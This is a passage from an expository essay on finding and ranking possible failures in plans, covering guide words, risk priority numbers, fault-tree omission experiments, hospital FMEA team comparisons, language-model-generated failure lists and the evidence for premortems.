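4. If the result is possible, look for its causes and consequences.
5. Record the existing safeguards and any further action needed.

Running a bath is an everyday example. The intention is for warm water to flow from the tap into the bath for ten minutes.

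| Guide word | What happens | Possible cause | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | The bath stays empty | The supply is off | Test the tap first |
| More flow | The bath floods the room | Somebody forgets the tap | Overflow drain |
| More heat | The water scalds the bather | Faulty water heater | Mixing valve that limits the temperature |
| Reverse flow | Bathwater enters the supply pipe | The pressure drops while a hand shower lies in the water | One-way valve |

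Most people asked how a bath could go wrong would mention flooding and scalding, but few would think of dirty water flowing back into the supply. The guide word "reverse" leads directly to that failure. Guide words work like a checklist, but they can help engineers find accidents that nobody has recorded before.

The method still relies on the team's knowledge, since somebody has to recognise that reverse flow is possible and work out what could cause it. If the drawings are out of date, the team will study a design that doesn't match the current plant. Because the team usually considers one departure at a time, it can miss accidents that require two. The meetings are also long, because a process with 50 steps, three intentions for each and seven guide words has 1,050 combinations to consider, many of them meaningless.

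### Ranking the failures

A long list of failure modes is hard to act on without some order of priority. Teams that use failure mode and effects analysis often calculate a risk priority number for each entry:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Engineers rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect in advance, with 10 the worst. They multiply the three ratings to get a number between 1 and 1,000, and deal with the failures with the highest numbers first.

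The method can give very different failures the same rank. A brake failure that could kill (10), but is rare (2) and fairly easy to detect (3), gets 60. So does a rattle that annoys the driver (3), happens now and then (4) and is harder to detect (5). Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019) point out in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* that 24 different combinations of scores give 60, and that 88% of the numbers on the scale can never occur. The effect of an extra point also depends on the other two scores. An extra point for severity adds 64 if they are both 8, but only 1 if they are both 1.

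Multiplying the scores has no clear meaning because they are ordinal, meaning they show only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose failure A scores 8, 3 and 2, for a product of 48, and failure B scores 5, 5 and 2, for a product of 50. B ranks first. If the team had labeled A's severity level 9 instead of 8, while keeping all the levels in the same order, A's product would be 54 and A would rank first, though neither failure would have changed.

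Multiplication does make sense for actual quantities. The probability of a failure, times the probability of not detecting it, times its cost in money, gives an expected cost. If each extra point on every scale stands for a tenfold increase, the scores should be added, because adding the exponents of powers of ten multiplies the quantities. Scores of 5, 5 and 5 then represent the same expected cost as 10, 4 and 1, since both add up to 15, but their risk priority numbers are 125 and 40. The 2018 IEC standard includes this additive version. Its totals have no gaps, but it produces more ties, since up to 75 combinations share one total.

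In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, the statistician Donald Wheeler (2011) prefers to avoid arithmetic by writing the three scores side by side as a code, with severity first, and sorting the codes in descending order. This puts the brake failure far above the rattle. One reader objected that it also puts 811 above 799, even though the failure with code 799 is only slightly less severe and is far more frequent and harder to detect. In their joint 2019 handbook, the American and German car industry associations replaced the risk priority number with a table that assigns each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority for action.

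Ciani and colleagues compared several formulas on a train's heating and air conditioning and concluded that none solves every problem without introducing others. They consider the ordinary risk priority number suitable in many cases, and suggest five-point scales because people often cannot distinguish ten levels. Wheeler calls all such numbers nonsense and never uses the method himself. But he thinks it can help before production starts, when there are no data, because going through the parts may reveal something everyone has overlooked. Making the list provides that benefit however the items are ranked.

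## How complete people's lists of failures are

A list of failures does not show what is missing from it, so researchers have measured omissions indirectly, and two methods have found large gaps. Psychologists removed branches from a finished fault tree to see whether readers would allow for the missing causes. Hospital researchers had separate teams analyze the same process and compared the results.

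### The car that will not start

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a set of experiments with a fault tree for a car that will not start. The tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students who took part imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and main figures.

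One group of 93 students saw the whole tree. A group of 29 saw a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a group of 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and other engine branches. Everyone read in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

Students who allowed for the missing branches would have added those branches' share to "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree gave 7.8% to "all other problems" and 39% to the three branches that the first pruned tree left out. The group that saw the first pruned tree should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but put only 14%. The group that saw the second should have put 61.1% there, but put 22.7%.

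| Branch | Full tree | First pruned tree | If students had allowed for the missing branches | If the missing causes did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |

The last column shows the remaining branches after the missing 39% is divided among them in proportion to their size. The students' answers were close to these figures, as if the starter, the ignition and tampering never caused a failure.

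The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The mechanics who saw the first pruned tree should have put 44.1% under "all other problems" but put only 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues called them "almost as insensitive as lay persons", which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to the right place and the students moved only 16%. But there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, so the difference is uncertain. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about a subject were also less biased by pruned lists but still did not adjust fully.

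These figures compare groups of readers with each other, so they measure consistency rather than accuracy. Even with the full tree, mechanics attributed 41% of failures to the battery and students attributed 26%, so at least one group was wrong.

*Fault Trees*, the original 1978 paper by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, also reported that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects. Readers judged a heavily pruned tree about as complete as the full one. In a second study, those who saw a pruned tree also thought that cars were less likely to fail to start. Leaving failures off a list can therefore make a plan look safer to someone using inversion.

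### Why readers overlook the gaps

Slovic and colleagues explained the result by availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A reader who sees no ignition branch does not think of ignition faults and so gives them no weight. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo found a similar bias among professional managers in 1988 and also favoured this explanation.

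In the same year, Edward Hirt and John Castellan suggested that readers may remember the missing causes but count them under other categories. Someone who finds no ignition branch might count a faulty spark plug under "other engine problems". On this account, readers assign a small share to "all other problems" because the category names are vague.

A reader might also trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, 1994) designed an experiment to distinguish these three explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people came up with.

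In 2005 Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed another explanation, that people start by dividing the total evenly among the branches they see and then adjust too little. An even split gives each of seven branches about 14% and each of four branches 25%. This would also explain why splitting a branch makes it seem more important, since two branches start with two shares.

The 1978 figures do not settle whether people failed to think of the missing causes or filed them under other headings. The first pruned group of students raised every branch by a similar proportion, as expected if the missing causes never came to mind. The mechanics raised the fuel system's share from about 10% to 23%, but raised the battery's much less. That looks more like filing causes under another heading, though with such small groups it could be chance.

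The explanations suggest different remedies. If people do not think of the missing causes, they need prompts, such as the guide words in a hazard and operability study. If they put the causes under other headings, clearer headings would help. If readers trust the tree too much, they need to know who made it and how.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is:

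P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Now suppose that A₁ and A₂ cannot both be true and together cover the same cases as A. The theory's central inequality is:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Listing the parts of a category gives it at least as much support as naming the category alone. Brenner and Koehler call listing the parts "unpacking" an implicit disjunction, which is a description that covers several possibilities without listing them. "All other problems" is an extreme example of an implicit disjunction because it lists none of the problems it covers.

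Suppose the named branches of a tree of car problems have a total support of 9 and "all other problems" has a support of 1. The judged probability of another problem is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If somebody then names three of the other problems, with supports of 2, 2 and 1, and leaves a remainder with a support of 1, the same set of causes has a total support of 6. Its judged probability rises to 6/(6 + 9), or 40%, although nothing about the car has changed.

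The experiments in *Support Theory* confirmed that unpacking a possibility raised its judged probability and that unpacking the alternative lowered it. The effect was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. The students in the car study had estimated frequencies out of 100, so their bias might have been even larger if they had been asked for the probability of a single failure.

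However, in experiments by Wisniewski and co-authors, unpacking an event into untypical examples made it seem less likely, contrary to the inequality. People seem to interpret a category through its typical members, and untypical ones draw attention away from them. For example, "battery trouble" might seem less likely if someone described it as "a battery that is too small, or any other battery trouble".

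How finely someone divides a list of failures can therefore change how risky a plan appears. They can make a plan they dislike look riskier by splitting its dangers into twenty entries, or make it look safer, if they like it, by putting them all under "other".

### Two teams, one process

Hospitals provide a more realistic test because their staff list failures from scratch instead of reading a finished tree. In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) asked two teams of seven at the same group of hospitals to analyse the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team included a senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes each. The teams worked separately, with the same start and end points for their analyses.

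The two teams described the process in much the same way, and by coincidence each listed 50 failures. Only 17 failures appeared on both lists, so each team found about a third of what the other found. Some of the differences are explained by who was on each team. The team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, while the team with four pharmacists included two separate pharmacy reviews.

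The teams also disagreed about which failures mattered most. They gave different risk priority numbers to all 17 failures that both had listed. Giving a dose at the wrong time, for example, scored 100 with one team and 576 with the other. Their lists of the five worst failures did not overlap.

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues made a similar comparison at a London clinic service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They matched two teams of five by profession and gave them the same map of the process. One team spent six hours on a form of failure mode and effects analysis, and the other spent two hours on a simpler method, in which the team asks at each step what would happen if staff did not follow normal practice.

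The team in the longer session listed 72 risks, and the team in the shorter session listed 61. The longer session's list fully matched 17 of those 61 and partly matched 11. The team in the longer session gave its highest rating to 12 failures that it wanted to analyse further, and the shorter session's list fully matched none of them. The same two people led both sessions, which could have made the lists more alike.

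The two teams at the clinic used different methods, so some disagreement is unsurprising. Shebl's teams agreed no better, even though they used the same method. Both studies had few teams, and the researchers had to decide whether differently worded entries meant the same thing. Even so, a hospital that relied on one team's list would have missed most of the failures a second team could have identified.

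Lack of time is one reason for short lists. Nine of the ten participants at the clinic thought the process needed more time. At a radiotherapy course described in *A group-based hands-on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, groups with little time for discussion listed mainly common failures, which people are most likely to remember without a list. Sometimes nobody makes a list at all. At a children's hospital studied in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 analyses in six months, completed eight, and dropped seven because the participants had no time.

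### Estimating what both lists miss

The overlap between two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how many failures neither contains. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose one team lists 20 failures, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the failures there are, its 20 entries are two thirds of the total, which must be 30:

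estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two lists together contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different failures, so about 5 remain unseen.

For Shebl's teams, the same calculation gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures. The teams found 83 between them, which leaves about 64. Potts and colleagues used a version of the formula that corrects for small samples:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

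Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared entries. Counting each partial match as half a match, they estimated that the clinic had 190 risks, of which the two teams had found about 110.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a match. The clinic's estimated total rises to about 258 if partial matches don't count, and falls to about 150 if they count in full. When two of the researchers first compared the lists independently, they agreed only moderately.

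The method also assumes that the lists are independent and that every failure is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold. Imagine a process with 100 possible failures, of which 20 are obvious and 80 are obscure. Each team has a 90% chance of finding any obvious failure and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team lists 18 obvious failures and 8 obscure ones, or 26 in all. The lists share about 17 entries, nearly all of them obvious. Together they name about 35 different failures, so about 65 remain unseen. The method estimates the total at 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40, which would leave only about 5 unseen.

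Failures that neither team could have thought of also make the estimate too low, because they add nothing to either list. For example, earlier investigations had shown that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between the clinic and other services, such as their family doctors. Both teams largely missed these risks because the map they worked from covered only what the clinic controlled. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinic took blood samples.

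People can also leave out a failure they have thought of. One of the clinic teams discussed whether patients understood their treatment, which earlier work had identified as a central safety issue. The topic did not fit the structure of the exercise, so the team left it off the list.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the teams' lists from the antibiotic study with the hospitals' own incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents reported over three years, 9 were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were doses that patients never received. A missed dose is only one entry on a list, but it accounted for nearly a third of the reported incidents. The two-list estimate gives the number of missing entries but doesn't measure how much harm they do.

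These incidents had already happened when the teams met, so the teams could have found them by reading the incident reports rather than by imagining more. Incident reports also have gaps, because staff do not report everything and some failures have not happened yet, but these gaps are unlikely to be the same as those in the teams' lists.

The two-list estimate can also be too high. If two teams divide the work or have very different expertise, their lists will overlap less than independent lists would. This may have happened to some extent with the pharmacists and laboratory manager in Shebl's study. The estimate is therefore more useful when both teams cover the whole process, and it is better treated as a warning that the lists are incomplete than as an exact count of failures.

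### Lists made with language models

Language models can produce another list with little effort. Nair, Court and colleagues tried this in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), on a system that automatically plans radiotherapy. Experts had already analysed the system twice, listing 68 failure modes for one type of treatment and later 290 for the wider process. Staff who knew the system then used four language models to look for more.

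The models produced 190 candidate failures. The staff rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 that the earlier analyses had not included. Most were minor, and only three had a risk priority number above 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study. In all three, either people assumed that the software or a colleague had done a check, or nobody had been assigned to do the check.

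Whether a failure counts as new can depend on wording. The highest-ranked new entry was that users skip a quality check, but the experts had already listed "necessary physics QA not performed". Nair and colleagues counted the two separately because they had different causes. The study also had no comparison group of staff who looked for further failures without a model, so some of the 79 might have turned up in any third round. The figures can't be used for a two-list estimate, which would require knowing how many of the experts' failures the models could find on their own.

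Judged against the experts' scores, the models were worse at ranking failures than at suggesting them. The models gave the 79 failures an average risk priority number of 110, while the experts' average was 36. The staff used models such as ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and better models have since been released.

Other studies also suggest that models can add to people's lists but leave things out themselves. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, describes work in which ChatGPT identified failure modes that human analysts had missed, in test cases that included electric scooters and car seats. In *SAFARI* (2026), a test of hazard analysis for road vehicles, models often identified the main malfunction but left out circumstances that made it dangerous, such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility.

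Giving a model better information makes its reports on faults more complete, but they can still have gaps. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) measured what share of the known chains of cause and effect a model included in its reports on engine faults. The model included 34% from its own knowledge and 71% when the researchers supplied material from a failure mode and effects analysis.

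A model's list is most valuable if its omissions differ from people's. Models learn from what people have written, so they may miss some of the same failures, especially those nobody has recorded. Giving the model and the team the same incomplete map would add to these shared omissions. The 67 duplicates also suggest that asking several models is not the same as asking several independent teams.

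### Defences against unlisted failures

No list of failures is certain to be complete, so a sensible plan includes some protection that responds to a failure's effects, whatever the cause. A smoke alarm, for instance, works even if no one predicted how the fire would start.

A margin is the gap between what a system must withstand and what it can withstand. Engineers who build a bridge to carry twice its expected load protect it against weak steel and mistakes in their calculations as well as heavy lorries. The student with the 9:00 exam can leave an hour early. If she reaches the door and learns that she needs an identity card, which was not in her fault tree, she may have time to go home for it, but the extra hour will not help if she has the wrong date and has already missed the exam.

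People tend to make margins too small because they are too sure of their estimates. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges contained it. An engineer who bases a margin on her own sense of uncertainty may need to widen it considerably.

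A margin can also change how people behave. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but they encourage people to build on the land they protect. Slovic and colleagues cite research that found average yearly flood losses were higher after the dams were built, because each flood did so much more damage.

Reserves are resources that a planner has not assigned to a particular problem, such as savings, spare staff or free days in a schedule. The planner can choose their size by checking what share of incidents earlier lists missed. The antibiotic teams' lists covered 13 of the 22 reported incidents, or 59%. If a ward with a similar record expects 10 incidents a year from the failures on its list, it should allow for about 17 in all (10 / 0.59). This is a rough guide, since unlisted incidents may be more or less serious than listed ones.

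Reserves are as vulnerable to common cause failures as backups are. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the control cables for the safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems.

Taking small, reversible steps limits the damage from a failure and gives people a chance to discover it. Suppose a company plans to give a new product to 10,000 customers, and a fault missing from its list of possible failures will harm one in 50 of them. A full launch would harm about 200 people. A trial with 200 customers would harm about four, with a 98% chance of harming at least one. That harm would reveal the fault and let the company limit the damage, provided that somebody is watching for harm and the company can withdraw the product.

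Trials are less likely to reveal rare or slow failures. A fault that harms one customer in 10,000 has only a 2% chance of appearing in a trial with 200 customers. Farmers and governments widely used the insecticide DDT before scientists had considered the side effects that later damaged its reputation. A short trial would probably not have revealed them, and nobody could remove the DDT that had already spread through the environment. When a failure would be slow to appear and hard to undo, a planner has more reason to expand gradually and keep the old method available, even after good early results.

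## Imagining that a plan has already failed

Teams leave possible failures off their lists when nobody thinks of them or when somebody does but says nothing. The American psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem to reduce both kinds of omission. In a premortem, people who are about to carry out a plan imagine that it has already failed and write down why.

### The procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the exercise as follows:

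1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally be too tactful to mention.
4. The project manager reads out one reason. Each of the others then adds a different one, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
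5. The project manager later goes through the list, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Some versions add steps. In a textbook from CUNY, the team sees the failure in an imaginary crystal ball and sorts the reasons into themes before revising the plan. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, gives a more detailed version in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*. The facilitator describes a failure so bad that former colleagues avoid each other's eyes in the street. The team then writes down risks in silence for up to 20 minutes, which keeps the most talkative members from steering everyone else. People take turns reading out one risk at a time because the first speaker might otherwise list everyone else's ideas too. EFCOG also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project.

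Klein gives an example from a project to supply software to military planners. One team member had said nothing during a long opening meeting. In the premortem, he pointed out that one of the algorithms would not easily fit on some of the laptops used in the field, so it would take hours to produce results that people needed quickly. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted the shortcut, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful.

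Klein claims that the main benefits of a premortem are that treating the failure as a fact helps people think of more and better reasons for it, and that the exercise makes it safe to voice doubts. The laptop story mostly supports the claim about voicing doubts, since the developers had a solution before the premortem began. Someone planning alone could get only the first benefit.

### The 30% figure

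Klein supports the claim about better reasons with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment did not show this. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons.

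A longer list can be less accurate. Suppose someone lists ten reasons a plan might fail, four of which are real dangers, and the premortem prompts three more that are not. The list is now 30% longer, but the share of real dangers has fallen from 40% to 31%.

The mistake has spread and grown. The 30% figure originally described a count of reasons, but EFCOG says the technique increased the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. A recent health study, *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, says it improved the accuracy of identifying future outcomes by 30%.

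Saying that an event "has happened" instead of "may happen" moves it into the past and makes it certain. Collins attributes the extra reasons to certainty. If that is right, a leader could get much the same effect without asking people to imagine looking back from the future, by saying, "This project will definitely fail. Why?" One plausible explanation is that people asked why a plan might fail can stop after two or three reasons and conclude that it probably won't, while people explaining a definite failure need reasons strong enough to account for it.

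### Lower confidence

The best-supported effect of a premortem is lower confidence in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. The students worked under five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list.

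The comparison with the group that listed cons is the most informative, because both groups looked only for weaknesses. The premortem group also assumed that the plan had failed, which probably explains its larger drop in confidence. Confidence rose again when the students proposed solutions, most of all in the premortem group. This recovery makes sense if the solutions would have worked, but the students never carried out the plan.

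In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked 53 students to judge a plan for responding to a security breach in their university's email system. Some imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. The students who imagined failure lost more confidence than the others, a large difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, although a sample this small gives only a rough estimate. Imagining success had no significant effect compared with the unrelated task.

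The largest set of trials is by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022), in *Problems with Premortems*. They ran three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total:

| Task | People |
|---|---|
| Predicting basketball playoff results | 937 |
| Predicting fantasy football results | 708 |
| Meeting a personal health goal | 615 |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 |

The participants worked on their own predictions and goals rather than a plan from a researcher. Depending on the study, the comparison groups imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome not specified as good or bad, or did nothing. The premortem lowered confidence, most clearly compared with imagining a good outcome.

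People may lose confidence in a plan after a premortem without having learned anything about it. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that explaining an imaginary event makes it seem more likely. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, people read psychiatric patients' case histories and explained why a patient might later have committed suicide or joined the Peace Corps. Even though they knew the event was hypothetical, they then thought it was more likely. A premortem asks people to explain a failure, so it could make failure seem more likely even if the plan is excellent. Veinott's students all judged the same plan, as did Keysor's, so these trials cannot show whether a premortem lowers confidence in bad plans more than in good ones.

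### Whether the lower confidence is more accurate

Confidence is well calibrated when it matches how often a person is right. About 80% of the statements that a well-calibrated person considers 80% likely are true. Testing calibration requires questions with known answers or plans with known results.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. In their first experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten questions as usual and stated how likely each answer was to be right. For another ten, they first wrote down all the reasons they could find for and against both answers. This made their confidence much more accurate, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they considered at least 90% likely.

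A second experiment with 200 people tested which reasons had helped. After choosing an answer, each person wrote down one or two reasons and then gave a probability.

| What people wrote down | Number of people | Accuracy of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One reason for their answer | 66 | No change |
| One reason against their answer | 66 | Significant improvement |
| One reason for and one against | 68 | Slight improvement, not significant |

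Koriat and colleagues suggest that asking for a supporting reason had no effect because people were already thinking of one. People asked for one reason for their answer and one against it often chose a reason against that merely qualified the reason for. Another 44 people gave a reason for each answer before choosing between them, but this did not help either. These results favour asking only about failure, as inversion does, over drawing up a balanced list. The flu experiment doesn't reinforce this, since listing only cons lowered confidence about as much as listing both pros and cons.

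People also found it hard to argue against their own answers. Of the 66 people who had to give a reason against their answer, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons for it. Darwin guarded against a similar tendency by writing down contrary facts at once. In the first experiment, people's confidence in an answer was closely related to the strength of the reasons for it but almost unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it.

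Koriat and colleagues also suggested that their instructions to choose the correct answer may have directed attention to reasons in favour. If the instructions had been to choose the incorrect answer, people might have looked for reasons against. With two possible answers, the two tasks are logically equivalent, but they "may not be psychologically equivalent". Koriat and colleagues did not test this idea, which is close to Munger's remark about helping and hurting a country.

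A trivia question is very different from a plan, and the result did not carry over to a large study of real legal cases. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to name the minimum outcome they would count as a win in a coming case, and to estimate their chance of achieving it. Before estimating, 212 of the lawyers had to say why they might fail, while the other 269 did not.

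Lawyers who had thought about failure and those who had not both estimated, on average, a 64.3% chance of achieving their goals. The lawyers achieved their goals in about 57% of cases, and those who had thought about failure were no better calibrated. The groups were large enough that thinking about failure is unlikely to have lowered the average estimate by more than about four percentage points. Eighteen lawyers declined to give any reason why they might fail.

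Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked the lawyers why they might fail but did not tell them to imagine that they had already failed, as a premortem would. The task therefore lacked the certainty that seems to matter in other experiments. The lawyers were also professionally committed to their cases, unlike volunteers answering questions about the Sabines. But many people who make plans have the same kind of commitment, so the result is a serious warning against relying on a simple list of reasons for doubt.

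The study also shows that lowering confidence can be a mistake. The 65 lawyers who put their chances at 45% or less on average estimated a 27% chance of success but succeeded about 48% of the time. An exercise that made them more pessimistic would have made their estimates even less accurate. Among these lawyers, those who had listed reasons for failure were better calibrated, but their average estimate was almost the same as that of the others (28% and 26%). The difference in calibration came from how often each group succeeded, and with only 27 lawyers in one group and 38 in the other, it may have been luck.

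### Other ways of considering the opposite

In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed people mixed evidence about the death penalty. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce their bias. They were less biased when asked to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had supported the other side. Like a premortem, this question gives people something specific to imagine rather than a general instruction to be careful.

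Imagining alternatives other than failure may also help. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites work by Edward Hirt and Keith Markman in which considering any other plausible outcome helped about as much as considering the opposite one. Someone planning a product launch might benefit from imagining that the product sold moderately well to unexpected customers. If so, part of the benefit of inversion comes from no longer assuming a single future, and imagining failure is only one way to do that.

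Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people how a past event could have turned out differently. People who had to think of ten ways found it hard, and they were more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely than people who had the easier task of thinking of two. They apparently took their difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched. By the same reasoning, a planner who struggles to find a tenth way to fail may conclude that the plan is safe.

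The experiment concerned past events, so it applies only indirectly to premortems. Klein's procedure sets no quota. People spend a few minutes writing whatever reasons come to mind, and the team pools the results. EFCOG recommends moving on when fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing. Demanding twenty reasons from each person would be riskier.

### Longer and better lists

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*, ran the strongest test of whether premortems produce better lists of risks. They randomly divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. Every team then had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes for the same project, which was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

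A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it. A risk had to score above 70 on both measures to count as good. Collins reports that the premortem teams found significantly more good risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan.

The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check the lists against what had gone wrong. The premortem teams were better at identifying the serious problems that the original planners had missed. This test is much closer to Klein's claim than the 1989 experiment was, because it compares people's reasons with real events.

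The evidence still has limits. With four to six people per team, the study had between 17 and 25 teams, all working on the same project. Gallop's dissertation on the study, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem did better in "three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests that it did not do better in all of them. The study also compared the premortem only with brainstorming, and a team using fault trees or guide words might have done as well or better.

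Premortems have a less consistent advantage over other exercises that focus on failure. In one laboratory experiment, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, either with a premortem or by imagining the worst case. The two methods produced similar numbers of solutions and reasons for failure, but different kinds of reasons. In another experiment, 82 people evaluated a complex, unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons. Premortems may help more when people have not yet thought much about a plan, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

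EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility. The sessions took about three hours each and identified 1,232 risks in total, an average of 32 per session. EFCOG concluded that premortems find risks far more efficiently than other methods, but its review had no comparison group.

Of 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems and the other 112 from later reviews of each part of the project. The premortems came first, so the reviews could add only risks that were not already listed. If the order had been reversed, the reviews might have had the larger share. For the same reason, the figures can't be used for the kind of two-list estimate that researchers made for hospital teams. They do show that premortems miss risks, and the missed risks were about as serious, on the whole, as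 those found.

People doing premortems also tend to blame causes outside their control. Gandhi and colleagues found that people who imagined failure gave more reasons involving things like bad luck or the weather, and fewer involving their own skill or effort, than people who imagined success. The lawyers' answers showed a similar tendency. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues sorted the first reason each lawyer gave and found that about a quarter of these reasons concerned the judge or jury, while only 3.2% concerned the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers on either side.

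Such reasons are sometimes correct. Someone predicting basketball results has no influence over the games, though someone with a health goal has less of an excuse. Outside causes can also be useful to identify, since a couple who can't prevent rain at their wedding can still hire a tent. But a team may list the recession and the weather and never mention that nobody has tested the software. To counter this, a leader could ask what the team might have done to prevent each reason on the list.

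### Speaking up

Klein also claims that a premortem frees people to express doubts. McKinsey Quarterly explains that they might hold back because the start of a project is usually its most harmonious time, when raising a problem can seem disloyal. Even when a leader asks for honest criticism, people may keep quiet to protect their own interests. In a premortem the leader has already declared the project a failure, so someone who explains the failure is doing what the leader asked.

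McDermott (2023) gives an example from a class that Klein taught in Orlando in 2022. Klein gave the participants time to look over the agenda and asked for comments. Nobody spoke, even though they had come to learn how to criticise plans and had little to lose by doing so. McDermott had noticed the odd order of events but said nothing, and only later realised that the silence was part of the lesson.

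Few trials have tested this claim. The students in the flu and email experiments had no boss to offend or promotion to lose, so the results mostly concern what people think of rather than what they dare to say. Keysor and colleagues also compared premortems done alone with premortems done in groups and found no difference in confidence, but with only 43 students, they could have missed a moderate effect. Gallop and colleagues came closest to a direct test. Observers recorded how often team members criticised ideas and offered different perspectives, and the researchers attributed part of the premortem's success to the differing views it brought out. But the teams were working on an exercise, so members did not have to criticise their own employer's project.

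The silent writing might be enough by itself to get people to speak up. If everyone must write something down and read it aloud, a quiet engineer will have to speak whether or not the leader has said the project failed. A trial could separate the effect of writing from that of imagining failure by having both groups write in silence and telling only one that the plan had failed.

### Better results

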